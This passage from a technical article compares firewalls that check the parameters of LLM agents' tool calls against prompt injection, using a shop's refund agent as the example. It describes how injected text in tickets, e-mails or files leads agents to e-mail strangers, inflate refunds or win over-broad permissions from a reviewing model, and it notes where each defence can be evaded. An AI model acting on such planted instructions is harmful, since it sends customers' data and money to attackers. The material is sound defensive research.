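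The solution is to give the tool the value that the firewall checked, in a form that the tool won't decode again. With an exact list, the firewall can send the list's own copy of the matching entry instead. Then, even if the conversion mistakenly matched the stranger's address to the courier's entry, the e-mail would still go to the courier.

The effect of some values can change after the firewall checks them. A link in the labels folder can point to a file in another folder, and somebody may redirect the link just before the tool opens it. To prevent this, the firewall has to open the file itself, check where it is, and pass the open file to the tool instead of its name.

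The ToolRosetta study applied the same idea to whole calls, using a parser to turn shell commands back into JSON. The argument for canonical forms relies on this reasoning and is not backed by a measured drop in evasion.

### Checking where a value came from

A list of allowed addresses can't include those of future customers. If the firewall tracks where each value came from, it can still distinguish an address in the shop's order record from one in a stranger's ticket, which it can't do by checking the text alone.

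Kekatos and colleagues' study shows why it matters. They took recorded agent runs from AgentDojo and two other collections and checked them with rules about what had happened earlier in each run. One rule, for actions that destroy something, is

$$\square\,\forall a.\ \big(\text{destructive}(a)\rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\big)$$

The square means "at every point" and the diamond means "at some earlier point", so the rule requires an approval before any destructive action. Similar rules covered payments and messages to outsiders. But the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary users also pay bills.

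Rules that considered where the payee came from were better at telling attacks from ordinary payments. But Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line of text got past a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The planted line no longer worked when they required the value to come from the lookup that was supposed to produce it. This stricter check caught as many attacks as before and flagged no more harmless runs. All these tests used old recordings, so no attacker had a chance to adapt to the stricter rule.

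For the shop, the firewall shouldn't accept a `to` address merely because it appeared somewhere in the session, since an attacker can put an address in a ticket. It should require `to` to match the `email` field of the order record, which a ticket can't change.

### ToolFence, step by step

ToolFence turns this idea into a rule for every parameter. Before the agent starts, a language model sorts each tool's parameters into those that carry authority, such as a recipient, and those that don't. The model uses tool descriptions that the operator has reviewed. It is instructed not to judge risk by fragments of names, which avoids the weakness of Praetor's patterns.

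Suppose a member of the shop's staff now asks the agent to refund order 7731 in full and e-mail the customer to confirm. A model reads this request and the reviewed tool descriptions, but no tickets, web pages or other outside text. It lists the calls the task needs, how many times the agent may make each one, and a binding for each parameter. A binding can be *fixed* to a value in the request or in a trusted record chosen beforehand (the paper calls this "attested"), *derived* from a named field in the output of a named tool, or *free*. For this request, the bindings might be:

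| Parameter | Binding | What the firewall accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id` in `get_order` | fixed | 7731 |
| `amount` and `currency` in `issue_refund` | derived | the price and currency that `get_order` returned |
| `to` in `send_email` | derived | the `email` field that `get_order` returned |
| `reason` and `body` | free | any text |

When the agent proposes a call, an ordinary program checks it without a language model. The program looks for a permitted call to the same tool, compares each fixed or derived value with its source, and checks that the agent hasn't used up its allowance. If a ticket has led the agent to e-mail a stranger, the call fails because the address doesn't match the order record. The call also fails if `get_order` hasn't run yet, because there is no record to compare the address with. A second refund fails because only one was allowed.

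If the plan left out a step that the task needs, another model decides whether to add it. This reviewer sees the user's request and an outline of the missing call, which gives the tool and the required origin of each parameter but not the values. It must refuse if the agent would be inventing a sensitive value. If it agrees, the program still checks the actual values.

Li and colleagues tested how much each part contributes by removing it. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent and a mixture of attacks from Agent Security Bench:

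| Version | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
| ToolFence without bindings | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without added steps | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |
| A model judging every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |

Without the bindings, nearly five times as many attacks succeeded, and the agent completed hardly any more of its users' tasks. This is direct evidence that checking individual values helps. The judge did almost as well as ToolFence at stopping attacks, and with 800 cases, the 1.9-point gap between them could be due to chance. The bindings have a clearer advantage in speed.

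Many benchmark attacks are weak tests of parameter bounds because they need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Li and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's pairs of tasks and attacks and found 524 of this kind and 85 in which the attacker uses the same tools with different values. ToolFence stopped every attack in AgentDojo, including those 85, on all four models tested.

An origin check can't reject a harmful value that the user supplied. A further test used 285 unauthorised calls, most of them made for the test by moving a permitted call to the wrong stage or repeating it. The rules on stages and repeats stopped 226, a check of the tool stopped 31, and the origin check stopped 23. The other five all came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so the number passed the origin check.

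### Who decides the origin

ToolFence's program can trace a value's source, but a model decides what that source should be. Other firewalls divide this work differently, and the division determines which steps an attacker's wording can still influence.

In *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), the person who writes the policy decides in advance which sources are trusted and which parameters need a trusted source. The user's request and selected fields that the application controls are trusted, but the text of a retrieved document is not. The program then records which values each source supplied. It rejects a value for a protected parameter if that value has appeared only in untrusted text, but accepts it if it has also appeared in a trusted source.

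With GPT-4o as the agent, AgentCap cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 45.6% to 5.1%. With the newer GPT-5.4, it cut the rate from 33.2% to zero. The share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. AgentCap makes six other checks before it allows a call, and Suresh and Gao didn't test it with only the origin check switched off, so how much that check contributed to the improvement is unknown.

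The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o show where a hand-written policy is weak. Some used parameters that its author hadn't protected, and others used fields that its author hadn't labelled. (A third group aimed only to change what the agent told the user, which no check on tool calls can prevent.) The published example banking rule protects the recipient of a payment but not the amount. In the shop, the same omission would let an attacker use a ticket to raise a 35-pound refund to a much larger amount, as long as the money went to the right customer.

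*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label the origin of each value while the agent is running, choosing from a short fixed set of labels. Ordinary rules, rather than the model, then decide whether to allow the call.

A model also drafts those rules before the firewall goes into use, and an administrator reviews them. Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples to logical statements, tests each draft. If $r$ is a combination of labels, $v$ a verdict, $P$ the rules and $A$ a safety requirement, Z3 looks for

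$$\exists r,v:\ \text{Domain}(r)\ \wedge\ P(r,v)\ \wedge\ \neg A(r,v)$$

The check looks for a possible combination of labels for which the rules give an unsafe verdict. If there is none, the rules meet the requirement for every combination. The check doesn't test whether the labels are correct. For example, rules that forbid any e-mail to an address from untrusted text will still allow the e-mail if the model wrongly labels that address as coming from the user.

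No attack in the AgentDojo test succeeded against ActGov. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, or about two out of 280. The success rates on AgentDyn were already fairly low without a defence, between 3.6% and 11.1%. These attacks target the agent, but someone who knew about the labelling model could write text aimed at that model instead.

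*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ToolFence. It has a model read the user's request before the agent sees any outside text and write a checklist of the values each call should have. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London and an injected instruction makes the agent try to book one from London to New York, the call fails the checklist even though it uses the same booking tool. When the agent departs from the planned sequence of tools, DRIFT allows calls that only read data and has a model judge whether other calls match the user's intent.

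Li and colleagues report that DRIFT reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 1.4%. In the ActGov study's test of DRIFT with the same model, the rate fell only from 3.6% to 1.5%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate in that study was 6.3% with DRIFT and 6.1% without it. The gap between the two undefended rates for GPT-4o mini, 30.7% and 3.6%, suggests that the studies used attacks of very different strength, so their results can't show which firewall is better.

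The four systems divide the decisions as follows:

| System | Who chooses the permitted source or value | Who finds the actual source or checks the value |
|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | a model that reads the request and reviewed tool descriptions | a program |
| AgentCap | a person | a program that uses the person's labels |
| ActGov | a model drafts rules, then Z3 and a person check them | a model that reads the run so far |
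| DRIFT | a model that reads the request | a validator that compares the call with the checklist |

### When a model writes the rules

If a language model writes the policy or labels the values, its output may again depend on wording. How much this helps an attacker depends on what the model reads. The models that write the rules in ToolFence and DRIFT read the user's request before any outside text arrives, so an instruction hidden in a ticket can't influence that step. The rules can still depend on how an honest user words the request. If a staff member writes "sort out order 7731", the model might permit a refund that nobody intended, or omit one that the customer should get.

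ToolFence limits such mistakes by requiring the model to point to the words in the request that authorise an action with side effects. A program checks that those words are there, but it can't check whether the model interpreted them correctly.

Other evidence suggests that badly written rules mostly block too much. Zhang and colleagues had three models write ActGov policies from the same examples, without human review. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded with any set of policies, but the share of harmless tasks completed ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%. Policies written for one benchmark also worked badly on the other. The agent completed 60.0% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks with policies written for AgentDyn, but 10.0% with policies written for AgentDojo. A shop that added a new kind of task would probably see many of those tasks fail until somebody revised the rules.

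Attackers can also influence a reviewing model that never reads their text. ToolFence was least effective against AgentLAB, a benchmark in which the attacker spreads instructions over several e-mails, calendar entries and files. With ToolFence in place, the attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-Max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defence. Li and colleagues explain that such an attack can make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the user's task. The agent then asks for permission to take that step, and the reviewing model may grant too broad a permission. In the shop, planted notes might convince the agent that every refund needs a copy of the invoice sent to an "audit" address.

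The shop can avoid this by letting the reviewer add only steps that read data, and asking a person about new payments or messages. That takes staff time and delays some customers. In Li and colleagues' tests, refusing all new steps left the agent completing fewer tasks under attack than it did with no defence.

### When a permitted value does harm

A value can have the right origin and still be wrong for the call. Suppose the agent looks up two orders in one session. Both customers' addresses come from `get_order`, so a simple origin check would let the agent send one customer's details to the other. The rule must also require the address and the order details to come from the same record. ToolFence links values this way in one example, where a verification code for order O99 fails when the agent tries to use it for order O17.

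Repeated calls can also do harm even when their values are correct. Dang gives the example of an agent that reads tickets 100 times to collect information, and suggests limits on repetition and an alarm for unusual volumes. ToolFence's allowances and the shop's running totals for refunds serve the same purpose.

The landlord example is harder because, if the user has already copied the attacker's account number into the request, every record of its origin will look correct. A bank could compare the number with earlier payments to the landlord or confirm it by phone, but this checks whether the user's information is true rather than where the number came from. The shop's order record has the same problem if a thief has logged in as the customer and changed the address.

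Free text is the largest gap, because the shop can't list every acceptable e-mail and the agent writes much of the text itself. ToolFence leaves free parameters unrestricted, which is reasonable only if the tool stores the text and does nothing else with it. A refund reason that a second agent acts on shouldn't count as free, and neither should an e-mail containing a voucher that the shop will honour, because both can authorise further actions.

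The shop can take the consequential parts out of the text by using separate parameters and fixed templates, as with the voucher amount. Some replies will still need the agent's own words, and for those a similarity bound or a judge may catch some of what an exact check can't. The shop can also limit what the agent reads before it writes. If the agent has opened only this customer's order, it has no other customer's details to put in the e-mail.
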